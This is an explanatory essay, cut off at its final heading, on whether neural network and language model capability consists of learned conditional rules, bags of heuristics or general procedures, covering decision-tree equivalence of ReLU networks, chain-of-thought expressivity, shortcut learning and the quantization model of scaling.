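# Whether AI capability consists of learned conditional rules, and what follows for generalisation

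## Rules, procedures and kinds of generalisation

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants and coding agents, now write software and prove theorems, but researchers disagree about what they learn in training. On the rule view, a model's capability is a very large stock of conditional rules, which are learned responses of the form "when the input has this pattern, push the output this way". On the algorithm view, models learn general procedures, which are short sets of steps that give the right answer for every input of a kind, seen or unseen. On the general-intelligence view, intelligence is a further ability, such as learning new skills quickly, that neither rules nor procedures amount to.

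The disagreement matters in practice because the accounts predict different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A system of local rules should fail on cases its rules do not cover, possibly with no outward sign, while a system with a general procedure should still work. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, sets out three possibilities for language models. They may mostly retrieve memorised training data in some approximate way. They may have learned heuristics (simple rules that usually work) that are far more numerous and detailed than those of earlier systems but still brittle, failing when the input changes in a way that should not matter. Or they may have something closer to the world models that people seem to use, which are internal representations of how part of the world works.

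### How a network learns

A network consists of simple units in layers. In a common design, each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a fixed offset, and passes on the total if it is above zero, or zero otherwise. Suppose a unit has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a weight of 1 on both, and an offset of −1. It outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is already a small conditional rule. Units in later layers respond to patterns among the outputs of earlier ones, and a large model has many billions of weights.

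Training sets a network's weights by trial and error, starting from random values. The network produces an output for a training example, a formula measures how far that output is from the desired one, and the training program adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a huge number of examples. Training favours whatever lowers the error, whether or not the developers had it in mind. *You Don't Know Jack About AI*, by Johnson-Yu and Shah, describes a network learning to separate pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The network may come to respond to pointed and floppy ears, although no one programmed it to.

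Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write an answer, software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer passage. Developers train the model first on vast amounts of text, then on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks whose results a program can check.

Most such models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as a series of additions to a shared running record. At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers. Attention components copy information between positions, other components transform the information at a single position, and each adds its result to the list. After any layer, the list equals its starting value plus everything added so far. This is one reason it is natural to describe a model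 as many small pushes on the output.

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps in one run. Written reasoning (chain of thought), the text a model produces step by step before its answer, loosens that limit because the model can use the intermediate results it has written down in every later run.

### Three ways to add

Three quite different systems could all answer "47 + 38" with 85.

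The first is a lookup table, which stores questions with their answers. It needs 10,000 entries to cover all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and about a trillion for numbers of up to six digits. It cannot answer a question it does not contain. Johnson-Yu and Shah point out that open-ended conversation makes the problem worse, since even "How do you bake a cake?" and "How do you bake a cake outdoors?" need separate answers.

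A set of heuristics takes less room. For 47 + 38, one rule might respond to "high forties plus high thirties" by favouring every answer from 80 to 88, and another might respond to the final digits 7 and 8 by favouring every answer that ends in 5. The only answer both rules favour is 85. Dividing the range from 0 to 99 into 20 bands of five numbers gives 400 rules about size, and the pairs of final digits need another 100. Those 500 rules replace the 10,000 entries and give the correct answer for every pair of numbers in the range.

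Cruder rules make mistakes. Bands of ten need only 100 size rules, but "forties plus thirties" covers everything from 70 to 88, so both 75 and 85 remain possible. Always choosing the likelier candidate gets three quarters of all sums right, but not 47 + 38. Many rules of this sort, with their outputs added up and no single procedure behind them, form a bag of heuristics. Researchers have found rules much like these inside real language models. The finer set of 500 would score perfectly on any test with numbers below 100, but it would have no size rule for 147 + 38. Extending it to six digits would take 40 billion size rules.

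The third way is column addition. To add 47 and 38, we add 7 and 8, write 5 and carry 1, then add 4, 3 and the carried 1 and write 8. The method needs the 100 sums of single digits, a rule for carrying, and an instruction to move one column left and repeat. These are enough to add numbers of any length.

Soar's *Arithmetic*, a demonstration program by John Laird, adds multi-digit numbers using if-then rules and a table of single-digit sums, with no built-in mathematical functions. One of its two ways of subtracting also has rules for cases where no stored fact applies. When the program must take a larger digit from a smaller one, it reaches an impasse, and these rules respond by borrowing from the next column.

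Computer science has a more general version of the point in the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. The machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and its whole program is a table of rules of the form "if you are in this state and see this symbol, do this and go to that state". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives one that adds 1 to any number, where a row of marks stands for the number. Four rules suffice:

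- In state A, on a mark, move right and stay in A.
- In state A, on a blank, write a mark and go to state B.
- In state B, on a mark, move left and stay in B.
- In state B, on a blank, move right and stop.

The table handles a row of any length correctly. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a table exists for every algorithm. No one can strictly prove the thesis, but no one has found a counterexample.

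Column addition and the bag of heuristics both consist of rules, but they differ in what the rules refer to and how often they apply. The rules of column addition refer to digits, which recur in every sum, and a loop applies them repeatedly, each time to the results of the step before. Knowing that a model uses rules therefore doesn't establish how it will generalise, so a proof that networks can be rewritten as decision trees (branching series of if-then tests) cannot settle the matter alone. A Turing machine has an endless tape for running such a loop, but a real computer has limited memory and a single run of a network has a limited number of layers. A model that had learned a correct procedure could still fail on very long sums, and from outside the failure might look just like that of a model whose rules didn't cover the case.

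Knowledge of the world comes in similar grades. Mitchell describes a scheme by the MIT professor Jacob Andreas that ranks models of the solar system by the questions they can help to answer. A lookup table covers only a fixed list of questions. A map of the planets shows which one is closest to the Sun, but showing where it will be tomorrow takes an orrery, a model with moving parts. Only a simulator that includes gravity can help predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. So asking whether an AI system has a world model is vague unless we specify which questions the model should help to answer.

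### From expert systems to shortcuts

The worry that rules will not cover every case is older than today's networks. In the 1970s and 1980s the most successful AI programs were expert systems, which applied if-then rules that engineers had drawn up with specialists. One of them, XCON, used about 2,500 rules to configure orders for the computer maker DEC, with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) called such programs "brittle", because they were hard to extend and usually failed to recognise their own limits. Its example was MYCIN, which matched specialists at recommending treatment for certain bacterial infections. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline, but the patient would most likely have died of the untreated disease before the course ended. Learned networks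 removed the need to write rules by hand, but by the late 2010s researchers were finding that they could be brittle too. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that image classifiers recognised cows on Alpine pastures but missed or misjudged cows on beaches. A network for skin lesions came to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions more often included one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that relied on recognising which hospital had taken the scan. All of these systems were small and narrowly trained by present standards, so they provide little evidence about what current language models learn, but they show that a good score can hide serious weaknesses.

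### What counts as new

Generalisation means doing well on inputs that were not in the training data. For decades researchers measured it by splitting a dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Inputs of the same kind as the training data are "in distribution", and inputs of a different kind are "out of distribution".

A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows that testing on a random split of the data can fail to reveal which rule a network has learned. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that kept this arrangement but performed at chance on pictures that didn't, so it had learned to classify by location rather than shape. Classifying by shape, by location or by the number of white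 pixels (the moons were smaller) fitted the training pictures equally well, so no test from the same distribution could have distinguished between at least these three rules.

Language research had the same problem on a larger scale. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reports that scores on GLUE, a popular set of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. Meanwhile, other studies kept finding failures in models with top scores on random splits, where training and test examples are drawn at random from the same data. The review covers 449 papers and sorts the tests into six types: new combinations of known parts, new grammatical structures, new tasks, new languages, new subject areas or styles, and robustness to accidental regularities in the training data. A slightly different division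 is more useful for the dispute about rules and procedures.

| What is new | Example | What it puts under strain |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of a familiar kind | 47 + 38, after training on other two-digit sums | A lookup table |
| Wording | "Ann had 47 stamps and bought 38 more" | The reading of the question |
| Combinations | 47 + 38, after training on high forties and high thirties, but never together | Rules tied to particular pairings |
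| Length | Twelve-digit sums, after training on six digits | Rules tied to size or position |
| The kind of task | 47 minutes plus 38 minutes, in hours and minutes | Any fixed procedure |

A system can pass one of these tests and fail the next. The 500 heuristics work on new examples but not on new lengths. Column addition works on both, but a system that uses it could still fail the stamps problem, because finding the sum in a story is a separate skill from calculating it. Column addition also gives 85 for the minutes problem, where the right answer is 1 hour 25. A general procedure works only for its own kind of problem. On the general-intelligence view, what matters most is the last row, which is how quickly a system can work out a procedure it did not have.

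With large language models, it is also hard to know which test questions are new to the model. Developers often keep the training data private, so outsiders cannot easily rule out contamination, meaning that the data contains test questions or close copies of them. In 2022, Hupkes and colleagues raised this as an obstacle to judging whether reported successes were generalisation.

The design of a test can also mislead. Geirhos and others had concluded that standard image networks rely on surface texture, because the networks labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that such hybrid pictures also spread the misleading texture over the background, which strengthens its signal, so they removed one cue at a time. A standard network kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without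 texture, but only 28 per cent when they shuffled small patches of the picture, which destroys local shape. With the same shuffling, people kept 76 per cent, and a network of the same design trained with a modern recipe kept 62 per cent. The standard network's weakness was therefore its reliance on local shape rather than texture, and better training removed much of it.

A typical heuristic error does not prove that a system has no better method. Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, had 304 English speakers read sentences, some of them odd ones like "The ball kicked the boy", and then answer a yes-or-no question from memory. When the right answer was "no", accuracy fell from 87 per cent for sentences containing one statement to 67 per cent for those containing three. When it was "yes", accuracy stayed above 94 per cent. The readers apparently remembered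 the words but not how the grammar connected them. Yet people can work out who kicked whom when the task requires it, as in proofreading.

### Looking inside

Because behaviour leaves so many questions unanswered, researchers also examine the network's internal activity. They train a probe, which is a small classifier, to read a piece of information from that activity, such as whether the last column of a sum produces a carry. If the probe succeeds, the information can be decoded from the activity, but the network may not use it.

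An intervention changes a network's internal activity while it runs, to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. For example, if a pattern of activity represents the carry in 47 + 38, removing that pattern should change the answer from 85 to 75.

In one common type of intervention, the researcher subtracts the average activity over sums without a carry from the average over sums with one to get *v*, then replaces the activity *h* with *h* + α*v*, where the number α sets the strength and direction of the change. If the answers shift as predicted, that is evidence of cause and effect, which a probe alone cannot provide.

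Both methods have limits. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe can find only a property that someone thought to look for. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention may disturb several things at once, or get its effect by a route the network does not normally use. They add that an analysis can correctly identify one pathway behind a behaviour and miss others. For example, a researcher might find a circuit (the part of a network that performs most of the computation for a task) for carrying digits in sums and overlook a few hundred heuristics that also contribute, or might equally find the heuristics and overlook the circuit.

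## Why every network can be written as a decision tree, and what that shows

For any network made only of the simple units described earlier, there is a decision tree that gives exactly the same output for every input. The proof is short and correct, but it supports the rule view much less than it seems to.

### From units to a tree

A unit of this kind is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). It adds up its weighted inputs and its offset to get z, then outputs max(0, z). It therefore makes one yes-or-no test, whether z is above zero, and outputs z if yes and 0 if no. In both cases, the output is a linear formula, meaning one that only multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers and adds.

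Once we know the results of all the tests in the first layer, each first-layer output is a linear formula in the original input. Each second-layer unit takes a weighted sum of those outputs, which is also linear, so the unit also performs a linear test on the original input. The first-layer results determine which test it performs. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so once all the results are fixed, the whole network is one linear formula. The network can therefore be written as a decision tree in which each test is a fork and each complete set of results leads to a leaf with a linear formula.

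Lee and Jaakkola (2019) give a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*. The first unit tests whether x₁ − x₂ + 1 is above zero. The second tests whether −4x₁ + x₂ + 4, plus four times the first unit's output, is above zero. If the first test fails, the first unit outputs 0, so the second test is whether −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 is above zero. If the first test passes, the first unit adds 4x₁ − 4x₂ + 4, and the second test becomes whether −3x₂ + 8 is above zero. The tree has a different second test on each branch, but the network produces both from one set of weights.

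*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) set out the general argument and extended it to image networks and to networks that process a sequence step by step. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) then stated it as a formal theorem covering every ReLU network whose layers run in order from input to output.

The tree can be enormous. Each unit can double the number of branches, so a first layer of 64 units allows 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, though no input can reach many of them. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to reproduce y = x² from 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 leaves, but some tests were redundant (a number below −1.16 is always below 0.32), and removing them left five, each fitting a straight line to part of the curve. For every x above 1, the network used 3.47x − 2.83, which gives about 32 at x = 10, where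 the right answer is 100. In this case, the tree shows that the network had learned rules for a range of numbers, not how to multiply a number by itself.

### Smooth units and attention

The exact equivalence depends on units whose output is made up of straight-line pieces. Many networks use units with a smooth curve instead, which a finite tree can only approximate because no finite number of straight pieces reproduces a curve exactly. Aytekin treats a smooth unit as having infinitely many pieces, which makes the tree infinitely wide even for one unit, and concedes that this may not be useful. When the only smooth step comes at the end, *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) leaves it out of the tree and applies it to the tree's output.

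Attention, the component that copies information between positions in a transformer, causes a further problem. In the standard form that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) give in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, position i receives a weighted sum over positions j:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) and sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

Here q, k and v (the query, key and value) are lists of numbers that the model calculates at each position with linear formulas, and d is the length of q and k. The score sᵢⱼ measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j, and the exponentials turn the scores into weights α that add up to 1. A final matrix then rescales the weighted sum of the values. Both α and v depend on the input, so attention multiplies one function of the input by another. Villani and McBurney show that such products produce higher-order formulas rather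 than linear ones. A finite tree with linear leaves can therefore only approximate a transformer, and a closer approximation needs more leaves.

### One rule applied ten times

A tree can also hide how simple a network is. Consider the function

T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

for x between 0 and 1. The first unit is always on in this range, so only the second matters. Up to ½ it is off and T(x) = 2x. Above ½ it is on and T(x) = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and the tree has two branches.

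Applying T to its own output gives a graph with two peaks and four branches, and each further application doubles the number of branches. After ten applications there are 512 peaks and 1,024 branches, but the network has only 20 units because it applies the same rule in each of ten two-unit layers. Starting from 0.3, the successive values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and so on, and the tenth is 0.8. A flat tree computes the tenth value in one step, using the rule 308 − 1,024x for inputs between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, but it needs another 1,023 rules for the rest of the range.

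*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) uses this function to prove that the difference in size can be unavoidable. In one case of the theorem, the network has 93 units in 62 layers, and even a decision tree with 134 million nodes misses its output by at least 1/64 on average if each leaf gives a fixed number. Lee and Jaakkola found a similar gap for networks whose output depends only on which units are on. In such a network, M units can encode a tree with 2ᴹ leaves because the branches share parameters, as the two versions of the second test did in their small example.

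The conversion is sometimes practical. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) converted small networks that control simulated machines, pruning impossible branches as they went. Checking the tree for safety was up to 21 times faster than checking the network. But in general the number of leaves is a poor measure of how many separate things a network has learned.

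### How many branches trained networks have

The repeated T is a theoretical construction, and ordinary training may not find anything like it. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) counted the regions into which trained networks divide their inputs. Each region corresponds to one reachable leaf of the tree. One network had 96 units in three layers and learned to recognise handwritten digits. Its 96 yes-or-no results allow 2⁹⁶ combinations, but a straight line through the space of possible images crossed only about 96 regions. For a network of the same size with two numbers as input, the expected total was about 4,608. Training changed the counts by at most a small factor, even when the networks had to memorise random labels, which more regions should make easier.

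The counts stayed low because repeated folding is easily disrupted. Each application of T has to stretch its input back over the full range from 0 to 1. According to *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), multiplying T by any number below ½ removes all the extra folds. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick added slight random noise to the weights of such a network, and most of its regions disappeared. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues had pointed out in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) that small enough changes always preserve the number of regions, so networks with very many regions are not isolated cases, though they may be rare.

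These results are some evidence that training does not readily produce deep repetition within a single pass. But they come from small networks on tasks that don't require repetition, and the low counts apply only to lines and planes. A digit image has 784 pixels, and for 96 units with that many inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's proven limit is 2⁹⁶ regions, which excludes nothing. It is also impossible to tell from the number of regions how many rules are independent. The repeated T has 1,024 regions but only one rule, and a network with 96 regions might have 96 unrelated rules.

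### Why the theorem leaves the dispute open

Any system with finitely many possible inputs has an equivalent table that lists the output for each input. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum passage length, so an exact table exists for its next-token probabilities, whether or not the model uses attention. A person can hear only finitely many questions in a lifetime, so someone could in principle list every possible question with the answer the person would give. That list would not show that the person answers by looking things up.

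In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue that behaving intelligently is not enough to be intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. When someone types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block held that it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking when they made the list. Whether or not he was right, the machine and a person could give identical answers in completely different ways, so we can't tell how a system works from the fact that a table could reproduce its behaviour.

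No one could build Block's machine, and no language model could be a complete lookup table like it. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ passages of 100 tokens, while even a model with a trillion weights has only 10¹². A model must therefore use the same weights for vast numbers of different inputs. It could do this with either a bag of heuristics or a general procedure.

Three empirical questions remain: how many independent rules a model has, how many inputs share each rule, and whether the model applies its rules repeatedly to their own results. The three ways of adding differ in these respects. Each entry in the lookup table covers one sum. In the set of 500 heuristics, each rule about size covers 25 sums and each rule about final digits covers 100, but the system applies them only once. Column addition reuses its stored facts in a loop. All three can be written as trees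 for numbers below 100. Unless supporters of the rule view say which arrangement they expect to find, critics can object that no evidence could count against the view.

### What one pass can compute

A transformer can apply a rule only a limited number of times in one run, because each run goes through a fixed number of layers. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this limit with a problem equivalent to following an object through a series of rotations and naming its final orientation, out of 60 possible ones. They trained small transformers to answer immediately, and gave them the correct orientation after every rotation during training. Models with 2 layers could follow about the first 8 rotations, those with 4 layers about 30, and those with 8 layers about 110. Models of every depth eventually lost track, but they could follow more rotations than they had layers,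 presumably because one layer can combine several neighbouring rotations.

Four-layer models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, at all lengths tested up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to chance, about 1 in 60. Accuracy was also at chance for models trained to write down only some of the intermediate orientations.

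Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give the general theory. A single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains what circuits can compute when their number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. If some widely believed conjectures hold, this excludes following every machine with a finite number of states, or always working out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets. Written steps extend the range, by an amount that depends on how many there are:

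- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about 10 steps for an input of 1,000 tokens), the gain is slight at most.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow any finite-state machine.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in that way.

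The proof constructs a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, writing one step for each step the machine takes. Attention retrieves what the machine last wrote at the current place on its tape. The construction assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer. It shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. In a test by He and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was given the rotation problem in words. Even with its full written reasoning, it was right 62 per cent of the time for 4 rotations and 29 per cent for 8.

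The written steps also matter a great deal on ordinary mathematics problems. When He and colleagues replaced the reasoning of four open models with filler and made them answer immediately, accuracy on a standard set of problems fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 per cent. These models had learned to reason in writing before answering, so the test may understate what a model trained to answer directly could do in one pass.

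Written reasoning therefore changes what the tree equivalence means. One pass is still a fixed tree, exactly or approximately, but a model that reasons in writing runs the tree many times, on a passage that includes its own earlier output. The tree then corresponds to the rule table of a Turing machine and the passage to its tape. A flat tree for the whole process would have to grow with each extra step, as the flat tree for T does. So a model could consist entirely of conditional rules and still carry out a general procedure, just as four rules are enough to add 1 to a number of any length. Real models have a maximum passage length, so a finite table for the whole process still exists in principle, but the same is true of a laptop doing column addition. Training may also produce shortcuts that work on short inputs and fail on long ones, and the equivalence doesn't show whether a given model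 has learned a general procedure or a shortcut.

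## The case that capability is a large stock of learned rules

Supporters of the rule view agree that a model holds a huge number of rules, most of them narrow, but they draw opposite conclusions. The sceptics among them think such a system fails on whatever is rare or new, because it has no rules for those cases. Others think that rules can feed into one another, and that enough of them would amount to very powerful AI.

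### Why training might produce rules

Both versions of the argument start from how little one layer of a network can do, which means that a model must combine many simple steps in each pass. It seems natural to call these steps rules, but that doesn't show that the model has a large stock of separate rules, because simple rules can also form a general procedure such as column addition.

A better reason is that training rewards narrow rules, because a narrow rule lowers the error whenever its pattern turns up. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* gives two examples from before large language models. A network that judged whether one sentence implied another relied on surface features, such as how many words the two shared, and did far worse when those features didn't help. Another network played Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bats a ball at bricks. When researchers moved the paddle by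 a few pixels, the network's play collapsed. It had been able to score well using patterns of pixels, so it had not needed a concept of a paddle. But a general procedure would also lower the error, so this argument shows only that training can produce narrow rules.

Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, suggests that people have to form abstract models of the world because their working memory, speed and energy are limited and their surroundings keep changing. A large network can store enormous numbers of specific rules, so it has less need to abstract. Mitchell offers this as a guess, and adds that machines may need similar constraints to generalise better.

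Networks also have limits, however. At 25 weights per rule, the 40 billion size rules needed to add six-digit numbers would fill a trillion-weight model. The argument that networks have room for enough rules is therefore convincing for facts and idioms, which a model can store one by one, but much weaker for skills like arithmetic, where the number of cases grows very quickly.

### Fitting the pattern without finding its source

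Mitchell compares a large collection of heuristics to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets by adding small circles (epicycles) to larger ones. The predictions were mostly accurate, but the scheme was hard to adapt to new questions. Mitchell's main example is a small network trained on the board game Othello, which seems to track the board using many rules, each about a small part of it. These rules would be of little use on a larger board.

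Rohit Krishnan makes the same comparison in *Epicycles All The Way Down* and distinguishes a pattern from its generator, the rule that produced it. As with the pictures of stars and moons, a learner that fits the data may have found the wrong rule. Krishnan cites Gold's theorem, which implies that for a rich enough class of programs, no method is guaranteed to find the right one from positive examples alone. The theorem applies to any learner, including people, so it can't by itself explain why networks would do worse than we do.

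Krishnan also trained small transformers on elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so eight if-then rules define the whole system. A model that learns these rules can predict any number of steps by applying them repeatedly, whereas predicting ten steps ahead directly means handling about two million possible combinations of 21 cells. Krishnan reports that the models fitted patterns without reliably learning the rules behind them, and had similar trouble with sums of a few simple waves. These experiments were informal and used small models. They show that ordinary training did not find the process that generated the data, but not that a network could not represent it.

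Krishnan concedes that, with enough data, models find the underlying principles of some things, and that written reasoning helps them correct a wrong start. The remaining worry is that models also learn from examples how to reason, so their reasoning may have the same weakness. Krishnan expects machines that can do any job people do now but can't adapt to every new job people might think up.

### Rarity, difficulty and length

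The economist Tom Cunningham draws testable predictions from the sceptical version in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished draft from April 2026. Despite the title, the theory allows for more than a strict lookup table. It holds that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. This is based on the premises that language models have more training data than people and generalise less well from it.

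The main prediction is that a task's rarity, relative to its difficulty, matters more for models than for people. Cunningham's example is "chmess", a version of chess with altered rules. Both games can be equally hard, so comparing them separates rarity from difficulty. A typical person might play chess somewhat better than chmess, but a typical language model should be far better at chess than at chmess, because so much of its skill comes from imitation.

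A rare task should still be easy if it splits into common ones. Hardly anyone has asked a model to multiply 132 by 832 and then name the capital of Bolivia, but each half is familiar and the model only has to separate them. This refinement is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because whenever a model solves something new, a defender can say afterwards that the task must have split into common parts. Avoiding this requires listing the parts and measuring how common they are before the model tries the task. The theory also has to explain how a model learns to split tasks well, since that is itself a fairly general skill.

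Cunningham explains failures on long tasks in a similar way. A long task has more parts, so it is more likely to contain a rare one. Suppose one part in a hundred is rare and the model always fails on rare parts. It would complete about 90 per cent of tasks with ten parts, but only 37 per cent of tasks with a hundred. A model with a one per cent chance of failing on every part, however common, would have the same success rates. A fall in success with length is therefore evidence for the theory only if, among tasks of equal length, models fail more often on those with rarer parts.

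Another of Cunningham's observations has the same problem. Models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others, and Cunningham suggests that this is because the big laboratories train on similar data, so the same tasks are familiar to all their models. But scores would also be correlated if models differed in some general ability. The prediction about rarity best separates the sceptical version from its rivals, and unfamiliar games and unsolved mathematical problems are natural places to test it.

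### Many small tools

The ambitious version depends on chaining, where one rule is applied to the result of another. Suppose a model has 1,000 rules that each link a novel to its author, and another 2,000 that give ten facts about each of 200 authors. By chaining them, it can answer 10,000 questions such as "Which county did the author of *Emma* come from?", including questions no one has asked before. On this view, models generalise by combining familiar rules in unfamiliar ways, and larger models are more capable because they have more rules and more ways to connect them. A model might also plan or search, but only by applying rules.

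A bag of heuristics in the strict sense only adds up the outputs of its rules, so the ambitious version also needs the rules to chain together. This brings it close to the algorithm view, because a model that can chain its rules freely and reuse them for every input of a given kind has a general procedure. The ambitious version differs from the algorithm view only if most of the rules stay tied to particular subjects and only some of the possible chains work.

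The economist Robin Hanson held a similar view well before today's language models. In *I heart CYC* (2008), he defended Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from an earlier program that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that researchers overrated architecture, the overall design of a system. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson described intelligence as having many tools that are not fully general. He argued that most of the value in industry, education and academia comes from many specific tools and relatively little from the most general ones, and he expected the same to be true of intelligence. He also thought that people had overtaken chimpanzees through modest improvements that let them copy one another and accumulate discoveries, without a new overall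 brain design.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson's view. The Go program used one network where its predecessor had used two, and it reached superhuman strength after three days of playing against itself. But Go is a single game, and broad competence could still require thousands of tools even if one simple, powerful method is enough for Go.

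Language models are a harder case for Hanson, because one general training method gives them a wide range of skills. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, objected that Hanson's view had implied custom engineering for each skill. If that reading is right, Hanson was wrong about where the tools would come from, but a trained model might still consist mostly of specific tools. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, partly because it would need so many tools. That inference fails if training can produce the tools without anyone designing each one.

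### Smooth progress from many small steps

As developers add weights and data, a language model's average prediction error falls along a smooth and predictable curve, but particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for both. They suppose that prediction requires many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law. If pₖ is the share of examples that need the k-th most common quantum, then

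pₖ ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

where α is a positive number. A network that has learned the first n quanta still makes avoidable errors on examples that need any of the others. Adding up those remaining frequencies gives

Lₙ − L∞ ∝ 1/n^α

where Lₙ is the network's average error and L∞ is the error that would remain if it had learned every quantum. If α is 1, doubling the number of quanta halves the avoidable error. Each quantum arrives suddenly, but there are so many that the average falls smoothly.

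If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n grows in proportion to the size of the network. If a network also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, rarer quanta require larger datasets, so n grows only as the size of the dataset to the power 1/(α+1). When α is 1, halving the avoidable error takes twice as many weights but four times as much data.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even, and some subtasks were much more common than others. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average error fell along a smooth power law. This shows the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built separate skills and a power law into the problem.

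The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, leaving out the largest, which didn't fit the trend, the error fell with size as if α were about 0.083. At that rate, halving the avoidable error would take more than 4,000 times as many quanta. The error on some words dropped suddenly at a particular model size, but on most words it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most words depend on many quanta. They also acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation.

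To look for actual quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped the tokens for which training would adjust the weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense, including one of tokens that continued a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't support it much.

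Later papers use the model and criticise it. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a design that can express more kinds of computation should also learn ordinary text more efficiently. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain why a larger model gains less when unique data is scarce, since repeating the same text adds no new rare skills. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quanta researchers discover often don't correspond to recognisable skills, and that the model treats skills as independent when some build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites studies in which language models learned simple tasks before the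 tasks that combine them, and in which sorting examples into groups revealed sudden gains that the average had hidden.

Even if the quantisation model is right, it doesn't establish the rule view, because Michaud and colleagues count an algorithm as a possible quantum. One quantum might be a fact about Bolivia and another might be column addition. In the model, a question's difficulty depends on how often the training data requires the skills it uses, so a rare question need not be hard. A sum that appears nowhere in the data may need only a very common skill. The sceptical version follows only if the skills are narrow.

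### Whether the view can be wrong

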